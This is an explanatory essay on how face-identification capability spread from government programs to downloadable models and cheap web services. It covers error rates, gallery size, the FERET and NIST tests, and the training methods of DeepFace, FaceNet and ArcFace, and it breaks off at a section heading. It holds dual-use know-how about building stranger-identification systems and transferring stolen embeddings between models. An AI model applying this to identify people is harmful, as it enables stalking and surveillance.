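# How dangerous AI capabilities spread from frontier developers to small groups, with face identification as the case

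## What face identification is and how its spread can be measured

Face identification means using a computer to search a collection of photographs for the person who appears in a new one. Police use it to identify people in surveillance video, and licensing offices use it to catch people who apply under a second name. It is one branch of facial recognition, which *Facial Recognition Technology* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines as technology that identifies or verifies a person by measurable features of the face.

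The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for the earliest known work on face identification. The mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe addressed *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (1963) to the King-Hurley Research Group, which the Washington Post later identified as a CIA front. He concluded that recognizing faces among large numbers of people was beyond the computers of the time. Today the website PimEyes sells searches for faces on the web at $29.99 a month, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*. The components of the technology became available at different times, so explaining this change requires looking at them separately.

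Naming strangers counts as a dangerous capability partly because accurate results can be used to harm people. A stalker with one snapshot of a woman on a train can learn who she is, and GZERO Media warned that a motivated person could pay $300 for PimEyes's fuller service to do this. The same search can name the people in a photograph of a protest. Wrong matches harm people who resemble the person in the picture. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) names nine people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face search led to a photo lineup and a witness picked them out. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention pregnancy. Better software should reduce such mistakes, but it also makes it easier for stalkers to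 identify people.

### How a search works

*The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020) divides a modern system into detection, alignment and representation, followed by the comparison. In detection, a neural network gives the coordinates of a box around each face in the picture, with a confidence score. In alignment, the software usually locates a few landmarks around the eyes, nose and mouth. It then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points sit in standard positions, and crops it to a fixed size. A weak step limits every step after it. If the detector misses a face in shadow, for example, even the best recognition network cannot identify that face.

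The core step is representation, in which another network converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers also call it a "template" or "feature vector" (National Academies, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024). During training, developers feed the network many labelled photographs of many people and adjust it until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. The four specialised face models compared in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) all produce lists of 512 numbers.

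The software then needs a score for how alike two lists are. A common choice is cosine similarity, which for embeddings *x* and *y* is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The software scores the new photograph against every face in the gallery, which is the collection of known faces that it searches. It then sorts the scores and returns the best candidates, either a fixed number of them or only those above a chosen threshold.

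Argueta and colleagues ran such a search with modest resources. They used ArcFace, a pretrained model, to compute embeddings for some 24,000 police booking photographs and for a picture of the man they were looking for, then ranked the booking photographs by cosine similarity to his picture. Most of the computation happens before the search, since the network has to process each stored photograph only once. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), which reports tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the more accurate programs could search a million people in 4 to 500 milliseconds once the photographs had been processed.

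Face verification uses the same embeddings for a narrower task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. This takes one comparison, and the person has usually claimed an identity and is standing in front of the camera. Identification compares a photograph with every face in the gallery, and the person photographed need not know about the search. A good verification score can therefore be weak evidence that a system can identify strangers. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) dates the current era from the appearance in 2014 of Facebook's DeepFace model, which scored 97.35% on pairs of photographs from the web, a benchmark that Grother and colleagues call easy. A system that wrongly matched 1% of pairs of strangers would be tolerable for some verification purposes, but it would produce 10,000 false matches per search in a gallery of a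 million people.

The gallery is also separate from the training data. The network learns from training photographs how to tell faces apart in general, and the people in them may be people nobody will ever search for. The gallery holds the faces that a search can find, each with a name or a link to the page where the picture appeared. An operator can add a face to the gallery in a moment without retraining the network. Deleting the training photographs therefore does not affect an existing gallery, and the network remains just as capable if a gallery is emptied.

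### Misses, false alarms and the size of the gallery

Search systems are described by two error rates, for which Grother and colleagues give the standard definitions. The miss rate is how often a search for someone in the gallery fails to return that person. The false alarm rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns at least one match. Real uses nearly always involve both kinds of search, because nobody knows beforehand whether the person is in the gallery. Many academic tests search only for people who are, so they don't measure false alarms.

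An operator who raises the threshold gets fewer false alarms but more misses. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review ten cases an hour, or 240 a day. The office would set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.024 and accept the resulting misses. The increase in misses can be large. One leading program in the 2018 tests failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches among 12 million people, but missed 15.8% when the threshold limited false alarms to one search in a thousand. A detective with a single photograph may instead drop the threshold and look through the top 50 candidates by eye, in which case every search returns candidates even if the right person is not in the database.

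Gallery size matters because each added face is another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search for someone who is absent from a gallery of *N* people yields *N* / 1,000,000 false matches on average. That is 12 in a gallery of 12 million and 3,000 in a gallery of 3 billion. The false alarm rate, which is the chance of at least one false match in a search, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the false match rate per comparison.

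| People in the gallery | Expected false matches at one per million comparisons | Chance of at least one | Rate per comparison that would keep the false alarm rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 billion | 3,000 | practically certain | 1 in 300 billion |

This arithmetic treats the gallery as a random draw of unrelated people. The chances, but not the expected counts, also assume that each comparison is independent of the others. Real galleries violate both assumptions. Grother and colleagues list twins, siblings, parents and children, and people of the same national origin among the causes of extra false matches, as well as chance similarities such as similar spectacles. In their test with twins, five leading programs almost always returned one identical twin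 when the other was searched. Some systems also adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so their errors do not grow in simple proportion to it. The figure of 3,000 therefore illustrates how errors grow at a fixed threshold and is not a forecast of what a particular product would return. A firm with billions of faces will set a far stricter threshold or show only the top of the list.

The top of the list is much more reliable than the table might suggest, because the right person usually scores higher than even a close lookalike. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) reports tests on galleries of 100,000 to 80 million faces in which accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of gallery size, so each doubling of the gallery lowered accuracy by about the same small amount. The National Academies put the success rate at 99.9% for searches among 12 million people using clear photographs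 of cooperative subjects. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) estimates that Google's FaceNet model would pick the right person for 62% of people in a gallery of all 7.53 billion humans. That estimate deserves some caution because it assumes that everyone is in the gallery and extends a curve from tests on up to a million faces by a factor of several thousand. The method's typical error for techniques of this kind was already about ten percentage points when it extrapolated only tenfold. Still, face search plainly can work in a large gallery, and the size is mostly an advantage for someone who wants to name a stranger, since a small gallery probably does not contain that person.

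Searching a larger gallery tends to turn up closer lookalikes, who may then be mistaken for the person sought. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students memorise men's faces and then look at lineups of six photographs. In most lineups, the right man was replaced by the software's closest wrong match from a gallery. That match's average similarity to the right man rose from 0.18 in a gallery of 500 photographs to 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. The students picked the wrong man in about 8% of lineups with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. The experiment used only eight target faces, all of African-American men, and its largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection than the other two, so size may not explain the whole jump. The galleries that police search are orders of magnitude larger. The search that led to the wrongful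 arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

### What a builder needs

Building a model for such searches requires a method, training data and compute. The method consists of a network design and a way of training it to produce useful embeddings. The training data are many photographs of many people, with labels showing which photographs are of the same person. Compute means the computing operations that turn the method and the data into a working model. A builder who can obtain a finished model can skip all of this, as Argueta and colleagues did with ArcFace. A builder can also rent access to a model. Raji and Fried describe how suppliers moved from selling complete software packages to offering trained models as online services, which any developer can connect to a product.

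No finished model comes with a useful gallery. Governments have theirs from passports, licences and arrests, but a private builder has to collect one. A test by Rubab and colleagues suggests that a stolen gallery of embeddings could be useful even to someone who runs different software. When they searched one face model's embeddings with another's, the right person came first less than 1% of the time. After they fitted a simple rotation to convert one model's embeddings to the other's, the figure rose to 98.5% for people left out of the fitting. The method requires embeddings of the same photographs from both models, and the test covered only about 150 people.

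The last ingredient is willingness to deploy. An organisation may have the model and the photographs but refuse to let the public search for strangers because it worries about lawsuits, its reputation or the harm the searches could do. A less scrupulous organisation may launch such a search even with worse software. Willingness is harder to observe than the technical ingredients because a product that was never launched leaves few traces, but anyone who ignores it will tend to attribute delays to technical difficulty.

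### Five dates and the lags between them

A capability does not spread on a single day, so measuring its spread means choosing events that leave a record:

1. **First shown.** A frontier actor, meaning an organisation at or near the best performance of its time, demonstrates a stated level of performance.
2. **Matched by others.** Other organisations reach the same level on the same or a comparable test.
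3. **Downloadable.** Anyone can obtain a trained model that performs at that level and run it.
4. **Sold cheaply.** A person without technical skill can buy the capability at a price that an individual can afford.
5. **Used for harm.** Someone documents a case in which the capability injured a person.

The lag is the time between a frontier actor reaching a level of performance and some other group reaching it, and its length depends heavily on which two events are compared. In an invented example, a laboratory shows a capability in year 0, a rival matches it in year 1, a model appears for download in year 3, a subscription goes on sale in year 6 and the first documented victim comes forward in year 7. A writer could truthfully report a lag of one year or of seven. The obstacles also differ between intervals. The time from the first showing to the first match mostly reflects the method, training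 data and compute, while the time from a downloadable model to a cheap service has more to do with collecting a gallery and being willing to open it to customers.

The start date for measuring the spread has to be chosen as carefully as the end date. Face identification took about half a century to reach small firms if the count starts at Bledsoe's attempt, but only a few years if it starts at DeepFace. Neither date marks when a computer could reliably name a stranger among millions, because Bledsoe didn't achieve the task at scale and DeepFace did well at verification, which is a different task from identification. A useful measure of the lag requires specifying the task, the gallery size and the error rates before choosing the dates.

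Some dates are also firmer than others. Papers, downloads and price lists usually carry a date, but a secret program may have reached a given level of capability years before outsiders learned of it, and victims of a face search may never discover how a stranger found them. The recorded dates for the first demonstration and the first harm are therefore the latest possible ones. Harm can also come out of sequence, since a police force with its own gallery can arrest the wrong person long before the public can buy face searches.

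## Government programs, shared photographs and public tests, 1964 to 2013

Governments paid for much of the early work on face identification because they had suspects to find and photographs to search. To compare competing methods, US agencies gave researchers a common set of photographs and later ran public tests of commercial software. The shared photographs and public tests also helped people whom no agency had funded.

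### Measured distances and eigenfaces

Bledsoe concluded that the computers of the time could not do the task alone, so he divided it between people and a machine. Between 1964 and 1966 he, Helen Chan and Charles Bisson built a system at Panoramic Research, a firm in Palo Alto, California, with money from an intelligence agency. An operator used an electronic tablet to mark points on each photograph, such as the centres of the pupils and the corners of the eyes. The computer converted the points into 20 distances, including the width of the mouth, and returned the stored faces whose distances were most similar. Operators could process about 40 pictures an hour, according to a University of Texas memorial to Bledsoe quoted in History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*. At that rate, one operator would have needed 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of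 full-time work, to enter a million photographs.

Head position was a harder problem than speed. When someone turns away from the camera, the pupils look closer together in the photograph. The program tried to correct for this by estimating how far the head was turned and tilted, then calculating the distances as they would appear from the front. That calculation requires the three-dimensional shape of the head, which a single photograph does not show, so Bledsoe used a standard head based on measurements of seven real heads. He also listed lighting, expression and ageing as difficulties.

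The matching seems to have worked, but the project did not produce an automatic system. Peter Hart continued the work at the Stanford Research Institute after Bledsoe left Panoramic in 1966. The computer consistently beat people at matching faces in a set of more than 2,000 photographs, although people had still done the hard part, which was finding the features. Few outsiders could build on the work because the sponsor's secrecy kept most of it unpublished. As late as 2014, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it held Bledsoe's reports.

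Wilson, Barnes and colleagues (1994) recount in *Face Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement Applications* that research largely lapsed in the 1980s and revived around 1990. They credit the revival partly to faster hardware and to demand for surveillance of drug traffickers and terrorists. Cuts in defence research also pushed laboratories towards civilian projects.

One result was eigenfaces, a method that Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 1991, and which needed no operator to measure anything. To a computer, a grey picture of 256 by 384 pixels is a list *x* of 98,304 brightness values. The software averages many such pictures to get a mean face *m*, then finds the directions *u*₁, *u*₂, … in which the pictures differ most from that mean. Displayed as pictures, these directions look like ghostly faces, hence the name. A new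 face is then approximately

*x* ≈ *m* + *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ, where *w*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · (*x* − *m*),

and the computer compares short lists of weights *w* instead of whole pictures. The weights are a forerunner of today's embeddings, but the method finds its directions without using any information about who is in which picture. Often the largest differences between pictures come from the lighting, so moving a lamp can change the weights more than changing the person does. Pentland's own collection of about 7,500 images avoided the problem, with controlled lighting, frontal views and the eyes always in the same place.

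### The FERET photographs

Researchers still could not tell whose method was best. Each laboratory tested on its own pictures, and most collections covered fewer than 50 people, according to Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996), in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*. To address this, the US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started the FERET program in September 1993 through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Army Research Laboratory ran the program, which received 24 proposals and funded five groups to develop software. It also hired George Mason University in Virginia to photograph volunteers.

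Each volunteer signed a release form and looked at marks on a wall while a photographer took at least five views on 35-millimetre film. Raji and Fried put the funding at $6.5 million and count 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. The final collection held 14,126 images of 1,199 people. The funding comes to about $5,400 a person, although it probably paid for more than photography.

The army gave one part of the collection to researchers and kept the rest for tests, so that nobody could tune a program to the test pictures. Anyone who wanted the photographs had to apply in writing. At first the army considered only researchers in the United States, because of legal questions about people's rights to their own images. More than 50 had access by May 1996. *Evaluation Report* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) counts more than 100 groups outside the original program.

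For the tests, officials carried data tapes to each laboratory, watched the software run and took the tapes away. In August 1994, MIT's program ranked the right person first in 80% of searches of a gallery of 317 people. The gallery grew to 831 people in March 1995. Photographs taken on a different day from the gallery picture were especially hard to match, and accuracy on them fell by more than 10% as the gallery grew from 100 people to 831.

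Joseph Atick, who ran a neuroscience laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York, had no FERET contract but asked the army to test his program anyway. The army did so in November 1995 without learning how the program worked. An army report recorded that it did about as well overall as the two funded programs that had taken the same test, and significantly better on pictures of slightly turned heads, though there were only 33 of these. Atick's company, Visionics, was soon selling face recognition software.

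### What an open test gives a newcomer

When FERET ended in 1997, face recognition was mostly found in laboratory prototypes. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*, a page on the first vendor test, describes systems on sale three years later. Customers had trouble choosing between them, and Blackburn and colleagues complain that vendors quoted outstanding accuracy figures that were virtually useless without details of the tests behind them. NIST therefore designed a common test, which two navy centres ran and any company selling a system in the United States could enter.

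The organisers wrote to 24 companies in February 2000. Eight signed up and five took part, including Visionics, Banque-Tec International and a German firm. One of those that withdrew called the test "too unconstrained" for its current product. Each entrant had to make more than 192 million comparisons among 13,872 images and disclose what its system cost. The sponsors supplied the photographs and the scoring. They did not pay the vendors, but they kept the live trials short to spare them the expense of a test lasting several weeks.

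Shared photographs save newcomers the cost of building a collection like FERET's, and they let developers check whether a change improves a program. After the March 1995 test, the army released more images to the groups that had taken it. When MIT retook the test in August 1996, its program was substantially better at matching photographs from different days. MIT had also changed its method, so it is unclear how much the extra photographs contributed.

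Competitors can also use published results to decide which ideas to copy and where to spend their research money. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes how the second vendor test tried two new techniques. Fitting a three-dimensional model of a head to a photograph significantly improved the recognition of people who were not facing the camera. Using video instead of still pictures brought no improvement.

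The certificate may have helped a small firm more than the technical lessons did. A police department can hardly judge an unknown company's software, and the company can't easily arrange an independent trial on tens of thousands of people. In the main 2002 test, eight firms' systems had to verify identities while wrongly accepting no more than 1% of impostors. The best accepted 90% of genuine users and the worst 34%. Cognitec, a German company, tied for first with Identix of Minnesota. Route Fifty's *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003) named the top three firms as the most reliable, although it got Cognitec's name wrong.

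The organisers of both tests warned that their reports were not buyer's guides. But Blackburn and colleagues also write that the sponsoring agencies would treat the results as a major factor in future purchases, and that vendors unofficially wanted a test to prove their product was the best. The number of participants rose from five in 2000 to ten in 2002 and 22 in 2006, when they came from ten countries. This increase is only weak evidence that the tests attracted participants, because growing demand would have attracted some of them without any test.

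### Police trials and September 11

Some police forces began using face recognition before it had produced good results. At the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, in January 2001, police used software from Viisage to compare the faces of people entering the stadium with photographs of known offenders. The system flagged 19 people in a crowd of about 70,000, and police arrested none of them. Later that year, Tampa's police connected Visionics software to street cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district. They stopped using it in 2003 without having caught anyone.

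The 2002 test helps explain these disappointments. With a watch list of 300 people, and a threshold at which 1% of people not on the list triggered an alarm, the best program detected and correctly identified 69% of the people on the list. At a stadium with 70,000 spectators, the same threshold would produce about 700 false alarms. The test also used good visa photographs, which are much easier to match than pictures of a moving crowd. Viisage did worse than the leaders and was one of five firms that scored 65% or less in the verification test.

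Searching booking photographs suited the software better, because police can make a suspect face the camera and an officer can take time to check the possible matches. From the start, FERET's planners had imagined an electronic mugshot book that would show an investigator the 20 people who most resembled a face in a surveillance picture. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, across the bay from Tampa, began building a mugshot search system in 2001.

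The attacks of September 11, 2001 greatly increased official demand. In the USA PATRIOT Act, Congress ordered NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, which recognise people by their bodies. NIST and its partners ran the 2002 test in response to that law and a new border security act. Three agencies had sponsored the 2000 test, while the 2002 report lists 16 sponsors and supporters, including the FBI, the Secret Service, Australian Customs and the Canadian Passport Office. The State Department contributed 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from its archive of Mexican visa applications, about 31 times as many people as FERET had photographed in three years.

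### Why the capability stayed with institutions

Face recognition software was still of very little use to someone with a snapshot of a stranger. The best programs in 2002 verified 95% of people when both pictures were taken indoors on the same day, but only 54% when one was taken outdoors. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points for each year between the photographs. Raji and Fried add that a scarf, glasses or a new expression could also make the software of the period fail.

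Accuracy fell as galleries grew. The best program ranked the right person first in 85% of searches among 800 people and 73% among 37,437, a loss of two to three percentage points with each doubling. If that trend continued up to 12 million people, the figure would be roughly 50%. This is a long extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how much programs had improved by 2018, when a leading one failed in fewer than 1% of searches of that size.

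Governments could work around some of these weaknesses because they controlled how the photographs were taken. A licence office can photograph every applicant from the front under the same lighting and require a new picture every few years. A stalker or a private detective has to use whatever photograph is available.

Governments also owned the galleries. Ballard (2026), in *Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence*, traces police collections of criminals' photographs back to New York in 1858 and the State Department's demand for passport photographs to 1914. The states held driving licence photographs. But photographs filed by name are of little use to someone who has only a face. Ballard makes the same point about fingerprints, which became searchable in the 1890s when two police officers in Bengal, Qazi Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, devised a way to file them by pattern. Faces became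 searchable only with digital archives. In the FBI's list of possible uses, which Wilson and colleagues reproduced in 1994, the first drawback given for mugshot matching was that no database existed. The State Department began including photographs of all visa applicants electronically only in 2001.

By then a private company could buy the software, but it could search only the photographs of faces it had, such as those of its employees. The 2000 test therefore included a trial of the products in access control, or deciding whom to let through a door.

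Over the next few years accuracy improved most on photographs taken under controlled conditions. In 1993 the best software had rejected 79% of pairs showing the same person when set to accept one in a thousand pairs showing different people. By NIST's 2006 test the figure was 1% on very sharp portraits. Everyday photographs remained difficult. In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of more than 13,000 photographs from the web, and Raji and Fried describe how development then stalled as academics struggled with such uncontrolled images. NIST's tests drew on ever larger government archives, from about 1,462 people in 2000 to 14.4 million in 2013.

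## Published methods and downloadable models

In March 2014 researchers at Facebook posted a paper on DeepFace, a neural network that could tell whether two web photographs showed the same person almost as well as people can. They tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection that researchers had struggled with since 2007. The software has to label 6,000 pairs of photographs "same" or "different", and half the pairs show the same person. Hasnain's online reading log (2014) gives the accuracy as 97.25% in an entry of 13 March. By June, when Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) presented *DeepFace* at a conference, the figure was 97.35%, compared with 97.53% for people on the same faces.

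The best earlier program had reached 96.33% accuracy, so DeepFace cut the error rate from 3.67% to 2.65%, a reduction of a little over 27%. This meant about 60 more correct answers in 6,000. Facebook's method mattered more than the size of the improvement, because other groups could follow most of the steps from the paper.

### What Facebook disclosed

DeepFace learned its own measurements from the raw colours of the pixels, whereas earlier leading programs combined tens of thousands that engineers had designed by hand. Taigman and colleagues describe the whole process in enough detail for a competent engineer to imitate it. The software finds six points on the face and uses them to straighten the picture. It then finds 67 more, fits them to an average three-dimensional head and warps the face until it looks straight at the camera. The resulting image, 152 pixels square, goes into a network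 with nine layers and more than 120 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper gives the size of every layer, the learning rate and how it was lowered, and the number of passes through the photographs (about 15, which took three days).

The Facebook team also reported how the results changed when they simplified the system or used fewer photographs, which could save a competitor months of trial and error. Accuracy was 94.3% with only the simpler flat straightening and 87.9% with no straightening. Networks with fewer layers made more mistakes. When the team kept the same people but used only a tenth of the photographs, the share of faces the network assigned to the wrong person rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. Any reader could conclude that a deep network needed many pictures of each person, and that even Facebook would have gained from having more.

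Facebook did not release the training photographs or the trained network. The training set held 4.4 million labelled faces of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 photographs of each, and few organisations outside social media could have assembled a similar one.

The headline figure also overstates the accuracy of the basic method. A single DeepFace network, comparing embeddings directly, scored 95.92%, slightly below the previous record. Training an extra classifier on image pairs from the training portion of the test collection raised this to 97.00%. Combining several networks, one of them trained on a further private collection of 100,000 people, added the last 0.35 points. A newcomer who copied the main design perfectly would still have fallen short of the published result.

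### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at a task. The choice of task mattered, and over four years researchers found tasks that left newcomers with less to work out.

DeepFace's task was classification. For each training photograph the network gives a score *o* to every person in the training set, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

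*p*ₖ = exp(*o*ₖ) / Σₕ exp(*o*ₕ), with loss *L* = −log *p*ₖ,

where *k* is the person actually in the picture. Suppose there are three people and the network gives the right one a score of 2 and the others 1 and 0. The probability of the right answer is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%, and the loss is 0.41. Raising the right score to 4 brings the loss down to 0.07.

The system must also recognize people outside the 4,030 in the training set, so after training the engineers discard the final layer and use the 4,096 numbers from the layer before it as the embedding. With classification, newcomers no longer had to design facial measurements by hand. But it produces embeddings only as a by-product, and the loss does not directly require two pictures of someone outside the training set to have similar embeddings. Facebook compensated with its three-dimensional alignment, extra classifiers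 and multiple networks.

Google's researchers trained for closeness directly. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, posted in March of that year, describe a network that learns from three photographs at a time: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. If *f* is the embedding, the triplet loss is

*L* = max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + 0.2).

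The loss is zero when the stranger's picture is at least 0.2 farther from the anchor than the matching picture is, measured in squared distance, which runs from 0 to 4. If the matching picture is at 0.5 and the stranger's is at 0.9, the loss is zero and the triplet doesn't change the network. If the stranger's is at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the stranger's picture away from the anchor and the matching picture closer to it.

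FaceNet scored 99.63% with one network and an embedding of 128 numbers, without a three-dimensional head model or an extra classifier. It reached 98.87% with just a crop around the face, and a better face detector and simple alignment raised the score to 99.63%. Google trained it on 100 to 200 million faces of about 8 million people, a collection even harder for others to match than Facebook's. But a trial with a smaller network suggested that a rival might not need so many. On a strict test with Google's own photographs, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.1% as the training set grew from 2.6 million to 26 million pictures, then only to 86.2% with 260 million.

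The triplet loss required choosing triplets carefully, though. Most are too easy to teach the network anything, and always choosing the hardest can make it give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues assembled batches of around 1,800 faces, with about 40 of each person, and within each batch looked for pictures of strangers that were farther away than the matching picture but still inside the margin. They published this rule too, but a group at Carnegie Mellon University soon found that making it work took skill.

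ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues posted in January 2018, did away with the choice of triplets by returning to classification and making it harder. The network learns a direction for each person in the training set, and its score for a person depends on the angle between that direction and the embedding of the photograph. During training the software adds a penalty *m* to the angle *θ* for the right person:

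*L* = −log( exp(*s* cos(*θ* + *m*)) / [exp(*s* cos(*θ* + *m*)) + Σⱼ exp(*s* cos *θ*ⱼ)] ).

Here *θ*ⱼ are the angles to everybody else. The usual settings are *s* = 64 and *m* = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If a photograph is 30 degrees from the right person's direction and 60 degrees from the only other person's, the loss without the penalty is practically zero and learning stops. With the penalty, the software treats the 30 degrees as nearly 59, the probability of the right answer drops to 79%, and the loss is 0.24. The network can only reduce the loss further by moving each person's photographs closer together and farther from everyone else's, which is the arrangement a search needs. When training ends, the engineers discard the directions and compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

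After ArcFace was published, a builder with labelled photographs and enough computing power could train a face recognition model by changing a few lines of an ordinary classification program. Builders who could not download a finished model still had to obtain the photographs and computing power.

### From papers to downloads

Oxford's Visual Geometry Group matched much of the performance of Google's FaceNet within six months and was among the first to offer a downloadable model. *Deep Face Recognition* (Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman, September 2015) describes a network trained on 2.6 million web photographs of 2,622 people, roughly a hundredth as many pictures as FaceNet used. The network scored 98.95% on the Labeled Faces in the Wild test, slightly better than FaceNet did with a simple crop. On a test with video clips, it scored 97.3%, compared with FaceNet's 95.1%.

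The network that Oxford first put online was less accurate than the one in the paper. In October 2015, Brandon Amos, then at Carnegie Mellon, listed its accuracy as 97.27%, with a 99.13% version still to come. DeepFace scored 97.35%, which means it judged only about five more test pairs correctly. Amos also listed a model by a developer using the name AlfredXiangWu at 97.77%. The first downloadable equivalents of DeepFace therefore appeared at most 19 months after Facebook's paper.

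Oxford allowed only non-commercial research with its model, and Oxford University Innovation's *VGG-Face* page offers the technology for licensing. This restriction was only legal, because the downloaded file works the same for a company as for a student. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models*, a download page for a free software library, gives simple instructions for comparing faces, which are to remove the network's last layer and rescale the remaining numbers.

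Amos and others at Carnegie Mellon University wrote *OpenFace*, a free version of the method published in Google's FaceNet paper. It is dated 13 October 2015, seven months after that paper. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the code and trained weights, including commercially. The weights are the trained network's parameters and make up most of the download. Amos wrote that the team wanted to help people with cognitive impairments recognise those around them and did not support uses that violated privacy, but the licence does not prohibit such uses.

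OpenFace used Google's method but did not match Google's results. The first version scored 84.8% according to Amos's original account and 76.1% according to a later one. The team had trained that version on about 500,000 photographs of 10,000 people, the most they could get by combining the two largest public collections. In *OpenFace*, Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan (2016) still saw a large accuracy gap between public systems and the best private ones.

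The shortage of photographs explains only part of the gap. Three months after the first release, *OpenFace 0.2.0* (2016) reached 92.9% with the same half million pictures. Bartosz Ludwiczuk had pointed out on the project's mailing list that the software was wasting most of its computation. Twenty photographs of each of 15 people give 2,850 pairs showing the same person, and each pair can be the basis of a triplet. The old program ran three copies of the network on 100 triplets at a time, so it would have needed 29 rounds to use every pair. Instead, it used a few chosen at random. Ludwiczuk's version ran each of the 300 photographs through the network once and then combined the embeddings into triplets. Training time fell from a week to a day. Google's engineers had probably solved similar problems without describing every solution, but a public project could get help from strangers in working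 out what the paper left out.

| Model | Public by | Score on Labeled Faces in the Wild | What others could download | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace (Facebook) | March 2014 | 97.35% | Paper only | – |
| FaceNet (Google) | March 2015 | 99.63% | Paper only | – |
| VGG-Face (Oxford) | October 2015 | 97.27% for the first released network | Weights | Non-commercial research |
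| OpenFace 0.1 (Carnegie Mellon) | October 2015 | 84.8% or 76.1% | Code and weights | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
| OpenFace 0.2 | January 2016 | 92.9% | Code and weights | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
| ArcFace (InsightFace) | January 2018 | 99.83% | Code and weights | Non-commercial research |

A downloadable model took longer to match FaceNet's score. InsightFace, the open project where ArcFace's developers publish their work, clearly passed it with a model scoring 99.83%, about 34 months after Google's paper. The delay was at most that long, because other free models came close in 2017. InsightFace put its code under the permissive MIT licence but restricted its trained models to non-commercial research. A company could comply by training its own model with the code or by finding weights with fewer restrictions. For example, OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural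 networks, distributes a face model under an MIT licence dated 2017. The model represents each face as 512 numbers, and faces are compared by the cosine similarity of those numbers.

Later developers made the models even easier to use. A free package, also named deepface but unrelated to Facebook's code, runs several of them with the same few commands. *Pre-Trained Models for DeepFace* lists VGG-Face, FaceNet, OpenFace, DeepID and ArcFace, whose weights the package's author converted into a single format. Google never released its own FaceNet, so such packages use an independent imitation. So many people downloaded the converted weights that users kept hitting Google Drive's daily limit, and the files had to move to a new host.

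### Why 99% on this test can mislead

The test is too small to show whether a program that scores above 99% can search a national database. Half of the 6,000 pairs show the same person, so only about 3,000 can reveal a false match. Even a program that got all 3,000 right could still wrongly match as many as one in a thousand pairs of different people, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search of a million strangers' faces would return about 1,000 wrong people.

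The remaining errors are not very informative either. FaceNet's 99.63% accuracy corresponds to about 22 wrong answers. Schroff and colleagues checked the 13 pairs that were scored as errors because their network had called the faces different, and found that five were mislabeled and the network was right. A new model that gains a tenth of a percentage point gets six more pairs right.

Google's own stricter test is a better measure of the difficulty. The FaceNet network that scored 99.63% on the public test accepted only 87.9% of matching pairs from a million held-out photographs, at a threshold that also accepted one in a thousand non-matching pairs. That threshold would still be far too loose for searching millions of people. On one portion of those photographs, accuracy fell from 86.4% for faces of about 256 by 256 pixels to 37.8% for faces of 40 by 40, a size that a distant security camera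 might capture. The public test consists mostly of professional photographs of celebrities, and about three quarters of the people in it are men.

Naming people is harder still. *Face Model Zoo* lists a 2016 model from Northeastern University trained on about 8.5 million celebrity photographs. When 95% of its answers had to be correct, it could name the person in 73% of randomly chosen test pictures and 53% of difficult ones.

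Raji and Fried compare near-perfect benchmark scores like these with results from street trials. In eight London trials between 2016 and 2018, 96% of the people the software flagged as suspects were innocent passers-by. When almost nobody in a crowd is on the watch list, as at the Super Bowl, most alarms are false even with good software, but someone who had read only the benchmark scores would not have expected this.

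### Downloadable models and commercial leaders

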